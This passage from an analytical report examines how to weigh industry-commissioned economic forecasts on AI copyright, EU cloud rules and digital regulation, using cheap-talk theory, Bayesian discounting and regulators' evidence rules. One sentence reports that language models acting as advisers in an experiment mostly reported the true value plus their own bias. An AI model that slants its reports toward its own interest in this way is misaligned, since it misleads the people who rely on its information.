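Britain did not adopt an exception, and the figures for 2025 are now available. A fair test needs a single definition of investment, and the only usable one is that of the Stanford series, from which Europe Economics took its 2021 figure. Using the four technology companies' capital spending would require a separate count of what they spent in Britain. According to Stanford HAI, private investment in British AI companies was $5.9 billion in 2025. For 2024, Jain's *Billions Pour In as Investment in AI Hits New Highs* cites the previous Stanford edition, in which the American total of $109.1 billion was 24 times the British total, making the latter about $4.5 billion.

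| British AI investment | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe Economics, with an exception | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | +36% |
| Europe Economics, without one | $4.7bn | $4.0–5.3bn | −15% to +12% |
| Stanford, no exception in force | $4.5bn | $5.9bn | about +30% |

The study's figure for 2024 was close only by luck, because the world total it used was too high and Britain's share too low. Investment then grew almost as fast as Europe Economics had expected it to grow with an exception, even though Britain didn't have one. The stagnation and the decline were both wrong as predictions of what would happen under the existing law.

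Outside the United States, Britain's share of private investment in AI barely changed in 2025, slipping from about 11% to 10%. CCIA could argue that Britain still fell behind, because its share of worldwide investment dropped from about 3% to 1.7%. Worldwide investment rose by 127.5%, and Britain would have received about $10 billion if it had kept its 2024 share, so the shortfall is larger than the one the study predicted. But the United States accounted for about 91% of the worldwide increase, much of it in a few very large deals such as OpenAI's $40 billion funding round.

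The rest of Europe is a more useful comparison, because Europe Economics counted the EU among the places that already have a commercial exception. Investment across Europe rose by 7.2%. If Stanford's total for Europe includes Britain, as it appears to, investment in the other European countries was flat at about $15 billion. Investment therefore grew faster that year in Britain, which had no such exception, than in its neighbours. American copyright law may help to explain the American boom, but an exception like the EU's evidently did not produce a similar boom in Europe.

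None of this proves that an exception would have no effect, because nobody can observe a Britain that had one in 2025. Chance also matters with numbers this small, since a single $1 billion funding round would have added a sixth to Britain's total, almost as much as the low end of the predicted loss. Stanford's data also change between editions. Private investment in 2021 is $145 billion in the 2026 edition, not the $93.5 billion that Europe Economics used.

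The government's position during the year weakens the test further. Most respondents to its consultation rejected an exception, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. But Europe Economics tied its decline scenario to a formal refusal, and ministers formally dropped their preference for an exception only in March 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Investment in 2026 and 2027 will therefore be a better test of the scenario, though the government has not ruled out later reform.

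### ECIPE's €29 billion to €610 billion

The same steps work on a model that a reader can't rerun, such as the one in ECIPE's 2023 study of EU cloud certification rules. CCIA's European arm paid for the study, in which ECIPE estimated that the rules would reduce annual GDP by €29 billion to €610 billion about two years after taking effect. For the low figure, ECIPE assumed that only the most sensitive uses would fall under the rules, and for the high figure, that most of the economy would.

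ECIPE used a general equilibrium model, which simulates how prices, trade and output adjust in all industries at once. ECIPE describes the main steps. It first raised the cost of importing cloud services enough to stop the trade, then applied this barrier to an assumed share of each industry, listed in an annex. Next, it assumed how much of the lost supply European providers could replace, starting from their 13% share of their home market. Finally, it added the productivity growth that customers would lose without access to foreign innovation.

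The first assumption is the strictest, because it treats a restriction as a complete ban for every use it covers. The paper's list of partnerships includes a venture, majority-controlled by the French company Thales, that would offer Google's cloud technology under France's "trusted cloud" rules. Such ventures could keep much foreign technology available to European customers. ECIPE's replacement rates may allow for some of this, but a reader can't tell how much.

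Comparing the two-year and five-year results reveals the bigger problem. The report's summary gives five-year results only for the broad scenario, and those for the other scenarios are in a separate country breakdown by Bauer and Lamprecht.

| Annual loss of EU GDP | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow coverage | €29bn | €537bn |
| Medium coverage | €317bn | €555bn |
| Broad coverage | €610bn | €572bn |

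After two years, the modelled loss depends almost entirely on how many sectors the rules cover, and the narrow rule costs €29 billion. After five years, the narrow rule costs €537 billion, and broad coverage adds only €35 billion to that. If the same trend continued down to a rule that covered nobody, the model would still show a loss of more than €500 billion. The productivity term probably applies at nearly full strength whatever the coverage. Luxembourg's results show the same jump, from a gain of 1.2% of GDP under the narrow rule after two years to a loss of 3.8% after five. The €29 billion figure therefore cannot be used as the cost of a modest rule.

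A reader who cannot inspect a model can still compare its results with familiar totals. ECIPE's two-year estimate for broad coverage, a loss of 3.9% of GDP, is nearly as large as the fall in EU output in the 2009 recession. It is also almost twice the 2030 revenue of all public cloud services in the EU, which is €320 billion in the Commission's market forecast. Customers can gain more from a service than they pay for it, so a loss this large is possible, but it needs stronger support than an assumed ban. The estimate cannot be checked against actual results, because the draft rules that ECIPE studied never took effect.

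### When the model is withheld

A reader can check a good deal of a model with only a total and a method note. Working backwards from the total sometimes reveals a hidden input, as when CEPS divided out the 17% and found that CDI had applied it to all AI investment. The reader can also compare results for different years, countries or scenarios, which may contradict each other, as ECIPE's do. The counterfactual is usually described in words, so a reader can judge its plausibility without the spreadsheet.

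When a model is withheld, outside readers cannot confirm that the calculations follow the method note or find a slip in a formula. They also cannot see how far the total would move if one value changed, which matters most when several judgement calls multiply together. Nor can they learn how many versions the consultants ran before choosing one, and publishing the final model would not reveal that. A reader can still test the model without exposing confidential data by asking the consultancy for the result when the rule covers nobody, which should be zero.

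The checklist below covers both cases. How far to discount a figure that fails some of the steps is a separate judgement.

| Step | Question | Possible without the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the full report and method note | Do the total, the period and the conditions match the press release? | Yes, if the report is public |
| 2. Write the headline as a formula | Can you reproduce the total from the printed numbers? | Roughly, by working back from the total |
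| 3. List each input with its source | Does the source measure the same thing, for the same place and year? | Only for inputs that the report names |
| 4. Mark the sponsor's inputs | Which numbers came from the client, its survey or its earlier studies? | Partly |
| 5. Check the counterfactual | What does the study assume without the policy, and does the recent past fit? | Usually |
| 6. Separate gross from net | Who gains from the same change, and what merely moves elsewhere? | Usually |
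| 7. Change one input at a time | Which input could bring the total to zero? | No |
| 8. Look for an outcome | Has anybody since measured the same quantity on the same definition? | Yes |

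## How far should an interested party's forecast be discounted?

After checking a commissioned model, a reader still has to decide what number to believe. The discount is how far the reader moves the reported figure towards an independent estimate. Accepting the figure rewards exaggeration, but ignoring it throws away whatever the sponsor knows that others don't. Economic theory and simple statistics help the reader choose a point in between. The size of the discount depends largely on whether anybody can check the claim.

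### Claims that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver can't verify it, which economists call cheap talk. They proved that a biased sender can reveal only which of several ranges contains the truth. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) repaired part of the proof and confirmed the result.

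Suppose a rule will cost between €0 and €100 billion, with every value equally likely. A legislator wants to act on the true cost, while the sponsor wants the legislator to act as if the cost were €5 billion higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a bias of 0.05. If the legislator believed exact figures, a sponsor that knew the cost was €40 billion would report €45 billion. The legislator would learn to subtract €5 billion, the sponsor would then report €50 billion, and so on, so the legislator would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

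Ranges can keep their meaning. A legislator who learns only the range acts on its midpoint, so a sponsor whose true value lies on the boundary between two ranges must find their midpoints equally attractive. That condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, *b*. With *N* ranges, the shortest has length

[1 − 2*b* × *N* × (*N* − 1)] ÷ *N*,

as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Truthful AI Advisors*. With *b* at 0.05 and three ranges, the shortest is 0.133 long. With four ranges the formula gives a negative length, so a fourth message is impossible. The boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, or €13 billion and €47 billion. A sponsor can announce €61.4 billion, but the legislator learns only that the cost is somewhere above €47 billion.

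| Sponsor's bias, if the cost lies between €0 and €100bn | Most messages that can carry meaning | Uncertainty left (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| €1bn | 7 | €5.7bn |
| €5bn | 3 | €12.6bn |
| €10bn | 2 | €17.6bn |
| €25bn or more | 1, so no information | €28.9bn |

The standard deviation (sd) measures how far values typically lie from their average. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work through the €10 billion case, where the only boundary falls at €30 billion. The thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) imply that the maximum number of messages is three for any bias between about €4.2 billion and €8.3 billion, so the result does not require knowing the exact bias.

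In the best case, even three coarse messages remove more than half of the legislator's uncertainty, but the theory also allows an outcome in which the legislator ignores everything the sponsor says. People in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. So did the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues put in the sender's role, which mostly reported the true value plus their own bias. A reader who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true value, but readers of commissioned studies rarely know it.

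### Claims that somebody can check

Readers can learn more from a sponsor that can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose a cloud provider knows from its invoices whether moving a certain kind of application costs €100,000, €200,000 or €500,000. It wants legislators to think the cost is high, and an auditor can check any invoice it publishes. If the cost is €500,000, the provider will publish. A sceptical reader who sees no invoices therefore rules out €500,000, which gives a provider with a cost of €200,000 a reason to publish too. If the provider still publishes nothing, the reader can conclude that the cost is €100,000, so the reader learns the true cost in every case.

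Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that this reasoning requires a reader who knows which facts matter and what the sponsor wants, and who treats silence as bad news. Such a reader may not need a second party. If the reader lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition between interested parties does not generally bring out the truth, but it can when their interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will publish what the other would rather hide. In many other settings the reader needs both competition and scepticism. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which each party reveals less when there are more of them, and the reader ends up worse off.

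By this logic, a reader should assume that the values Public First withheld from its copyright model were the ones least helpful to Microsoft. That may be too harsh, since a consultancy can have commercial reasons for keeping a model private. The assumption also fails if the sponsor never had the information.

Most commissioned forecasts combine both kinds of claim, so it makes sense to discount each separately. In the €115 billion cloud estimate, the assumption about Article 31 is cheap talk even if the engineering cost estimates are sound.

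### Publishing the highest estimate

If a sponsor commissions several unbiased and equally noisy studies and publishes only the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be too high. With two studies, the higher estimate equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average gap is about 1.13 standard deviations, so the published estimate will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations too high. The table applies this to a rule that actually costs €20 billion, with estimates that have a standard deviation of €20 billion.

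| Estimates to choose from | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Average published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | €20bn |
| 2 | 0.56 | €31bn |
| 5 | 1.16 | €43bn |
| 10 | 1.54 | €51bn |

Ten full studies would be expensive, but a consultancy can produce ten versions of one model in an afternoon by changing its assumptions. Versions of the same model share most of their errors, which reduces the excess. If the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the highest of ten versions is about 0.77 standard deviations too high.

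A reader who knew how many estimates existed could subtract the excess that comes from choosing the highest, but sponsors seldom disclose the number. Sponsors also don't always choose the highest. CCIA, for example, took its €115 billion headline figure from the middle of ECIPE's three scenarios.

### A formula for the discount

A reader can combine an independent estimate with a sponsor's report by a standard method from Bayesian statistics. Call the independent estimate *m* and its standard deviation *s*. The sponsor's report, *r*, is the truth plus a bias plus random noise. The reader expects a bias of *μ* but is unsure of it, with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*. If all the errors are normal and independent of one another, the best estimate is

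*m* + *w* × (*r* − *μ* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *τ*² + *σ*²).

The weight *w* is the share of the remaining gap that the reader should close after subtracting the expected bias.

Suppose an independent study estimates that a rule will cost €20 billion (standard deviation 20), and industry reports €100 billion. The reader expects the industry figure to have an upward bias of €40 billion (sd 30) and noise with an sd of 20. Subtracting the expected bias leaves €60 billion, which is €40 billion above the independent estimate. The reader gives that difference a weight of 400 ÷ 1,700, or 0.24, which is the variance of the independent estimate divided by the total variance. The reader's new estimate is therefore 20 + 0.24 × 40, or about €29 billion. This is €71 billion below the industry figure, a much larger discount than the expected bias. Such a high figure suggests that the sponsor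 exaggerated more than usual, and the same calculation puts the likely bias at €61 billion and the likely noise at €9 billion.

| Change to the example | Weight on the report | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | €29bn |
| The reader knows that the bias is exactly €40bn | 0.50 | €40bn |
| Ten studies from the same sponsor average €100bn | 0.30 | €32bn |
| The report has no bias | 0.50 | €60bn |
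| The independent estimate is much less certain (sd 60) | 0.73 | €49bn |
| The sponsor reports €200bn | 0.24 | €53bn |

Ten studies from one sponsor barely change the estimate, because averaging reduces the noise but leaves the shared bias. The quality of the independent estimate matters much more. A reader who is too confident in that independent estimate will discount almost any report heavily, including a correct one.

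The formula also handles extreme reports badly. If the sponsor reported €1 trillion, the estimate would rise to €241 billion, although a sensible reader would conclude that something had gone wrong with the study. This happens because the normal distribution treats extreme bias as almost impossible, a poor assumption about lobbying. When a report falls far outside the expected range, the reader should go back to the independent estimate and look for the error in the study.

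### Where the bias term can come from

The expected bias should be estimated from a track record where one exists. Reference-class forecasting does this for public works. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, measures how far their outcomes departed from the forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast by a typical error. Bent Flyvbjerg calls this an "outside view" because it starts from the outcomes of other projects rather than the details of the new one. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005.

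The formula needs only the average and the spread of the errors in such a record. The average gives *μ*, and the spread gives *τ*² and *σ*² together, so the reader doesn't have to separate bias from noise. In the example, the spread is €36 billion.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, cites average cost overruns of 73% for information technology projects and 40% for railways. Britain was the first European country to require reference class forecasting, for government transport projects. Several of the reviewed studies found that it improved accuracy, including one of 420 buildings in Turkey. A study in Iceland found little reason to adopt it, perhaps because road and other transport forecasts there were already fairly good. Critics argue that complexity and ordinary error cause many overruns, and that forecasters can also be too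 pessimistic. A reader can use an average error without knowing its cause, but the cause matters when judging whether the error will recur in a different kind of project.

HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives British officials percentages to add to cost estimates, based on a similar record. Officials start with the upper figure for the type of project, which is 24% of capital cost for standard buildings and 200% for equipment and software development. They reduce it only as far as they can show that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million starts with an uplift of 51%, for a total of £151 million. Choosing experienced contractors, reusing a proven design and similar steps remove about 24% of the uplift, leaving 39% and a total of £139 million.

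These percentages can't be applied directly to technology policy. They come from a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, which lacked the data to suggest a figure for benefit shortfalls. HM Treasury instead tells officials to work out how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile, which is also a good test for a €1.2 trillion forecast. The direction of the bias differs too, because companies that oppose a rule have a reason to overstate its cost.

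Most of the few industry forecasts of environmental costs described earlier were more than double the outcome. Because these errors are ratios, the formula works better on logarithms. Suppose the independent estimate of €20 billion could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Suppose also that industry forecasts are usually double the actual cost, that this ratio is equally uncertain, and that noise adds a factor of 1.5. An industry forecast of €100 billion then gets a weight of 0.43. Halving it leaves €50 billion, which is 2.5 times the independent estimate, so the result is 20 × 2.5^0.43, or about €30 billion. This result depends less on the method than on the assumption that industry doubles the cost, which rests on a dozen environmental cases.

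A reader can make some corrections without estimating the forecaster's bias. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells officials not to count multipliers as benefits when they compare options, because almost any public spending has them. If a study reports benefits of €125 million using a multiplier of 1.25, a reader should first remove the multiplier, then apply any discount to the remaining €100 million.

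### When a small discount is enough

A number that outsiders have verified needs little or no discount, whoever paid for it. For example, Epic's expert estimated Apple's profit margin, and the estimate held up against Apple's objections in court. Europe Economics' inference of an investment loss from survey answers has not been tested in this way.

A finding against the sponsor's interest also deserves more trust. If the sponsor in the example, with its expected upward bias of €40 billion, reported a cost of only €10 billion, the formula would give €8 billion, and the reader should suspect that the true cost is lower still. But outsiders can misjudge what a sponsor wants, as with AT&T's internet unit, which won resources inside the company with a traffic claim that made the unit look weak.

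Agreement between opponents is useful because their expected biases pull in opposite directions. In the example, a report of €60 billion from industry alone leaves the estimate at €20 billion, because that is exactly what a reader would expect from an exaggerating sponsor. If a campaign group with an equal and opposite bias also reported €60 billion, the estimate would rise to about €35 billion. This works only if each side did its own calculation. CDI and CEPS both put the extra cost of the AI Act's requirements at 17%, but CDI had taken the number from the CEPS study, so their agreement added no evidence.

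### What happens when sponsors expect a discount

If readers always subtract €40 billion, they will take an honest sponsor's finding of €60 billion to mean €20 billion. To persuade them that the cost is €60 billion, the sponsor would have to claim €100 billion. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) models this problem by adding a cost of lying to cheap talk. That cost can be a penalty, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying, and it rises faster as the lie gets bigger.

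In Kartik's model, almost every sender inflates their claims, and readers adjust for it, so nobody is systematically fooled. Senders still bear the penalty for lying, because readers who expect inflation would underestimate anyone who told the truth. The highest claims are the least informative, since senders with quite different true values all make them. As the penalty for lying grows, claims come close to the truth, and as it shrinks, inflation increases and readers learn less.

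Sponsors in policy disputes may inflate their forecasts, as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment did when they had to disclose their incentives. Inflating is tempting because, under the formula, every extra €1 billion in the headline adds €0.24 billion to the reader's estimate, and the sponsor risks almost nothing if nobody ever compares the forecast with the outcome.

Readers can weaken the incentive to exaggerate by basing the discount on what the sponsor did as well as who it is. They should discount a forecast less if the sponsor published its model, gave up the right to review the text and has made accurate forecasts before. Scoring old forecasts is especially helpful, because a company that exaggerates can then expect a larger discount on its next forecast.

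### When insiders know more

Insiders may also be right when outsiders are wrong, and AI is a recent example. AI companies see models months before the public does. They also have an interest in forecasting rapid progress, because such forecasts attract investors and staff. Independent panels have less at stake, but their early forecasts of AI progress were much too low.

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems by mid-2022, but it solved 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions of specialists and of superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Its 2025 paper "Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament" compared their forecasts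 with what happened.

| What AI had achieved by mid-2025 | Probability specialists gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters, who had no particular connection to AI, were less accurate than the specialists on all four. Their general forecasting skill did not make up for missing knowledge of the field. The institute receives much of its funding from a foundation concerned about the risks of AI, which might welcome this finding, but the forecasts were on record before the results came in. The participants also expected faster progress on clean hydrogen than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

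In the formula's terms, the panels' estimates were too low and their standard deviations too small. A reader who had combined a superforecaster's 2.3% with a company's optimistic forecast would have dismissed the company's forecast even after assuming it had little bias. When outsiders have recently been wrong several times in the same direction, the reader should widen the range around their estimate, which gives insiders more weight.

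The companies' dates still call for caution. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the White House it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That period is not yet over, but progress since then, especially in mathematics, has been much closer to Anthropic's expectation than to the slow progress the 2022 panels foresaw. Also in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but Google, one of the most advanced users, put its own share at about half. Amodei had good information about his own company but generalized from it too quickly.

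Other insiders have been wrong by years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its first paid robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small number of cars in one city and an employee in each.

The direction of the bias is also harder to determine than it is for a study of compliance costs. A forecast of very powerful AI within two years helps a company raise money, but it gives governments a reason to regulate that company. A reader might therefore expect a fairly small bias but be very uncertain about it. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel still expected superhuman AI later than company leaders did. The experts may have corrected their earlier error by then, so the 2022 results give reason to doubt the panel's precision but don't show that it still underestimates the pace of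 AI progress.

Insiders have a large advantage in forecasting what their unreleased models can do, and a smaller one in forecasting how customers will behave. Google may know better than any outside panel how well its next model will write software. But the €1.2 trillion forecast depends on firms such as Romanian manufacturers reorganising their work around AI, and Google has no private information about how many will have done so in ten years.

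## What can regulators and legislatures require?

Readers who can't inspect a model have to guess how much to discount its result. Competition authorities and telecom regulators can often demand its data and code, because companies need their approval. Legislators seldom can, and studies written for them usually don't have to meet any standard.

### Evidence in competition cases

The European Commission's *Best practices for the submission of economic evidence and data collection* (2011) covers antitrust cases and merger reviews. It says companies should state their assumptions, show how changing them affects the result, and supply everything needed to repeat the calculation. Reports submitted without code and data are "unlikely to be given much weight". Critics who call an assumption unrealistic should also explain which fact the model gets wrong and why correcting it would change the conclusion.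 The guidance is not legally binding, so a company that ignores it risks only that officials will set its study aside.

The Commission also applies these standards to its own economists, and it lost a major case because it did not share the final version of a model. In 2013 it blocked the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of prices. UPS had seen only an earlier version, although the Commission completed the final one more than two months before its decision. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2019. By then FedEx owned TNT, and in 2022 the General Court rejected UPS's claim for damages.

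Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still uses *Suggested best practice for submissions of technical economic analysis from parties*, which its predecessor, the Competition Commission, wrote. Companies must be ready to hand over code and data "at very short notice", including the raw records and the programs that removed some of them. Spreadsheet models must include their formulas. For surveys, the CMA asks for the researchers' brief, the exact questions, how the researchers chose respondents and how many people did not answer. The government had no such rule when CCIA lobbied it with a poll of 500 people in British AI, and CCIA gave none of the sampling details.

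The CMA's *Merger efficiencies* (2026), in force since September, gives more weight to documents that companies wrote in the ordinary course of business, and to their record of delivering similar benefits after earlier mergers. Modelling done for the case has to rest on assumptions backed by evidence. Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that sells such modelling, objected to treating it as a fallback. The objection has some merit, since few companies write internal papers on whether they would pass savings on to customers. The City of London Law Society listed seven British mergers in which efficiency claims had failed, and saw a "strong tilt" against such claims. The CMA cites studies finding that in concentrated markets the promised benefits often don't arrive or don't reach customers.

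An authority can also turn a forecast into an obligation, which gives the company less reason to exaggerate it. In December 2024 the CMA cleared the merger of the mobile operators Vodafone UK and Three UK only after they made a binding commitment to carry out their £11 billion network plan over eight years.

### Data and code at the FCC

The FCC's main leverage over merging companies is its control of the review schedule. It aims to finish merger reviews within 180 days, but stops the clock when companies submit new evidence. In July 2011, during the review of its proposed merger with T-Mobile, AT&T began to rely on models that the FCC had not seen in final form. Benton's *FCC Stops the Clock on AT&T/T-Mobile Review* (2011) reports that the FCC said it would restart the clock only when its staff and authorised outsiders had enough material to evaluate the models. The FCC restarted it about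 five weeks later, after AT&T's fourth revision (Free Press' *FCC Restarts Merger Shot Clock* (2011)). According to a summary by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, staff then found that AT&T's engineering model overstated the merger's efficiencies and that AT&T had fed those errors into its economic model. The companies asked to withdraw their application, but the FCC still published the findings.

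Outsiders can see confidential files under a protective order. The FCC's *Protective Order* (2026) for the merger of two broadcasters, Nexstar and TEGNA, is typical. Only outside lawyers and consultants who take no part in a competitor's business decisions may read the most sensitive material, though staff of non-commercial groups can qualify. Each person signs an undertaking to follow the order, and the company that submitted the material has three business days to object. Those given access may use the data only in that proceeding and in lawsuits arising directly from it. Economists who had opposed the AT&T merger on Sprint's behalf examined AT&T's simulation model under a protective order, but could use only public data when they published *An Economic Analysis of the AT&T-T-Mobile USA Wireless Merger* (2013).

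The same restriction keeps evidence from legislators. When Scurato (2019) testified to a House committee about the T-Mobile and Sprint merger, colleagues at Free Press had read the companies' confidential filings, but Scurato could not use them in the testimony.

Companies outside the merger can also object. In 2015 a federal appeals court threw out an FCC order that would have let outsiders see contracts between television networks and pay-TV providers (Donahue, 2015, *DC Circ. Shoots Down FCC Merger-Review Disclosure Order*). The networks feared that competitors and trading partners would learn their terms. WLF (2015), a legal foundation that defends business interests, conceded that improper disclosure happened only "on very rare occasions", but one leaked document was still online.

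T-Mobile and Sprint shared their modeling with reviewers but kept adding to it during the FCC's review of their merger. They submitted a larger engineering model in September 2018 and a new merger simulation in November. T-Mobile (2018) supplied the raw data, processed data and code with the simulation, and the FCC gave the public three weeks to comment. The union CWA complained that the companies had brought in new economists with a new model five months after first making their case. The companies submitted more analysis in March 2019, and the FCC approved the merger with conditions in autumn 2019. Pausing the review clock gives opponents time to respond, but it doesn't limit how often a company can submit new analysis. An authority that keeps every version can at least see which assumptions the company changed.

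### Bodies that check official estimates

Governments are interested parties in their own bills, and several have created bodies to check the governments' estimates. Britain set up the Regulatory Policy Committee in 2009 to rate the quality of departments' impact assessments. In November 2024 the committee judged the assessments for the Employment Rights Bill not fit for purpose, rating eight of the 23 red. Ministers proceeded with the bill, which became law a year later.

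The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has more power. A Commission proposal normally needs the board's positive opinion, although the Commission can proceed after two negative ones. The board rejected the first drafts of the impact assessments for both the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It cleared the second DMA draft, with reservations, on 10 December 2020, five days before the Commission published the proposal.

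That assessment still understated the costs. The Commission expected the DMA to produce €221–323 billion in benefits from innovation alone, at a total cost of €44–51 million. Of that cost, 15 gatekeepers would bear €21 million, or €1.4 million each. *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact* (Feasey, Monti and de Streel, 2026), the CERRE paper, finds that the Commission and the gatekeepers both appear to employ more people on the Act than the Commission expected. The Commission had also overlooked potentially larger costs, such as services that companies delay or withdraw. Amazon, Apple and Google were among the project's supporters, but the paper is equally critical of a study for CCIA that estimated compliance costs at €1 billion a year by scaling up one gatekeeper's claims.

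The FCC had a similar problem in 2011. AT&T pointed out that the agency had dismissed the jobs the company promised from an $8 billion investment, but credited its own broadband fund with about 500,000 jobs (Converge Digest's *AT&T Blasts FCC Staff Report*). The FCC's staff were right to subtract the merger's layoffs, but the agency's claim about its own fund deserved the same scrutiny.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), founded in 1974, produces forecasts for the US Congress and makes no policy recommendations. When Congress ordered the sale of 800 MHz of spectrum in 2025, CBO's estimate of about $85 billion in revenue counted towards the budget, regardless of the mobile industry's predictions. CBO also regularly compares its past forecasts with outcomes. But it mainly estimates effects on the federal budget. It reports whether a bill's mandates would cost private companies more than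 a threshold set by law, and leaves the wider economic effects to studies like NERA's $300 billion estimate.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress founded in 1972, covered those wider effects. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it, and its advisory panels included both industry representatives and their critics. In 1984 it published a paper concluding that a near-perfect missile shield was too remote a prospect to guide policy, and it refused the Pentagon's demand to withdraw the paper. Its full reports often took more than a year, too long to inform many bills, and in 1995 a new Republican majority ended its funding of about $22 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now does some similar work.

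### Virginia's data centres

A legislature can also do its own research. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres and exempts them from sales tax on their equipment. In December 2024 the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) published *Data Centers in Virginia*. Earlier that year the consultancy Mangum Economics had estimated the industry's economic contribution in a study for the Northern Virginia Technology Council, whose members include data centre companies.

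| | Mangum Economics | JLARC |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in Virginia | about 78,000 | 74,000 |
| Contribution to the economy | $31.4bn of output | $9.1bn of GDP |
| State revenue per dollar of tax forgone | not in the headline | 48 cents |
| Effect on a typical household's power bill by 2040 | not in the headline | $14–37 more a month |

The jobs figures nearly agree because both include jobs from construction and from spending by suppliers and employees. The money figures differ mostly because output includes every sale, as in the 5G forecast for 2035, while GDP includes only the value added at each stage.

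JLARC's greater contribution was to study questions that the industry had no reason to fund. It reported that most of the benefit comes from construction. A typical data centre needs up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it opens, so many of the 74,000 jobs depend on companies continuing to build. JLARC also hired energy consultants, who forecast that Virginia's demand for power would double within ten years if nothing constrained it. In the industry's favour, JLARC found that data centres were paying their share of current power costs.

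JLARC's tax result also depends on what companies would have done without the tax break. In 2019, JLARC estimated that 90% of the investment by exempt companies would have gone elsewhere. If the 48-cent return is based on that share, and the true share was only 45%, the return would be 24 cents.

### New Zealand's review

Officials who can't afford new research can review existing studies. In August 2026 New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation published *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a review of AI's economic effects. Almost all of its roughly two dozen references are academic or official. One comes from an AI company, Anthropic, and none is a consultancy's estimate for a technology firm.

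Le Quesne and colleagues explain why forecasts of growth disagree. Economists who expect AI mainly to automate existing tasks predict small gains, while those who expect it to speed up research predict much larger ones. Daron Acemoglu, one of the more cautious economists, estimates a total productivity gain of less than 0.7% over ten years. The consultancies behind Google's €1.2 trillion figure estimate an 8% gain in GDP, so a minister who had read only their work would not know how much of that result depended on one contested assumption.

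The review gives no numerical range, which limits its use in a cost-benefit analysis. Le Quesne and colleagues judge that the evidence fits the cautious view, but the literature they cover ends in early 2026. Productivity statistics lag behind technology, and some of the cautious projections date from 2021 and 2024, when AI systems were far weaker. A review like this needs updating at least once a year.

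### Registering studies in advance

The main gap in all these arrangements is that a sponsor can commission a study and never release it. EU food law partly addresses this. Since March 2021, companies that need a safety opinion from the European Food Safety Authority have had to notify it of the studies they commission for the application, including each study's title, scope and start date. If a company does not do this and has no good reason, the authority can treat the application as invalid, and a new one may face a six-month delay.

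Medical research suggests that registration can greatly affect reported results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Treatments and trial methods also changed over that time, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

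Regulators or legislatures could require the sponsor of a policy study to enter the client, the author, the question and the planned method in a register when it signs the contract. Filing would take about an hour, and officials could keep the entry sealed until the study was published or a year had passed, so that opponents didn't learn a company's strategy. The register would reveal abandoned studies, but not the versions of a spreadsheet that a consultancy tried and rejected.

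### Publishing models that officials cite

In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), a US federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not rely on its staff's studies of radio interference while blacking out parts of them. A legislature could extend this principle to outside studies. A department citing Public First's £220 billion figure would then have to publish the values behind "minor" and "moderate".

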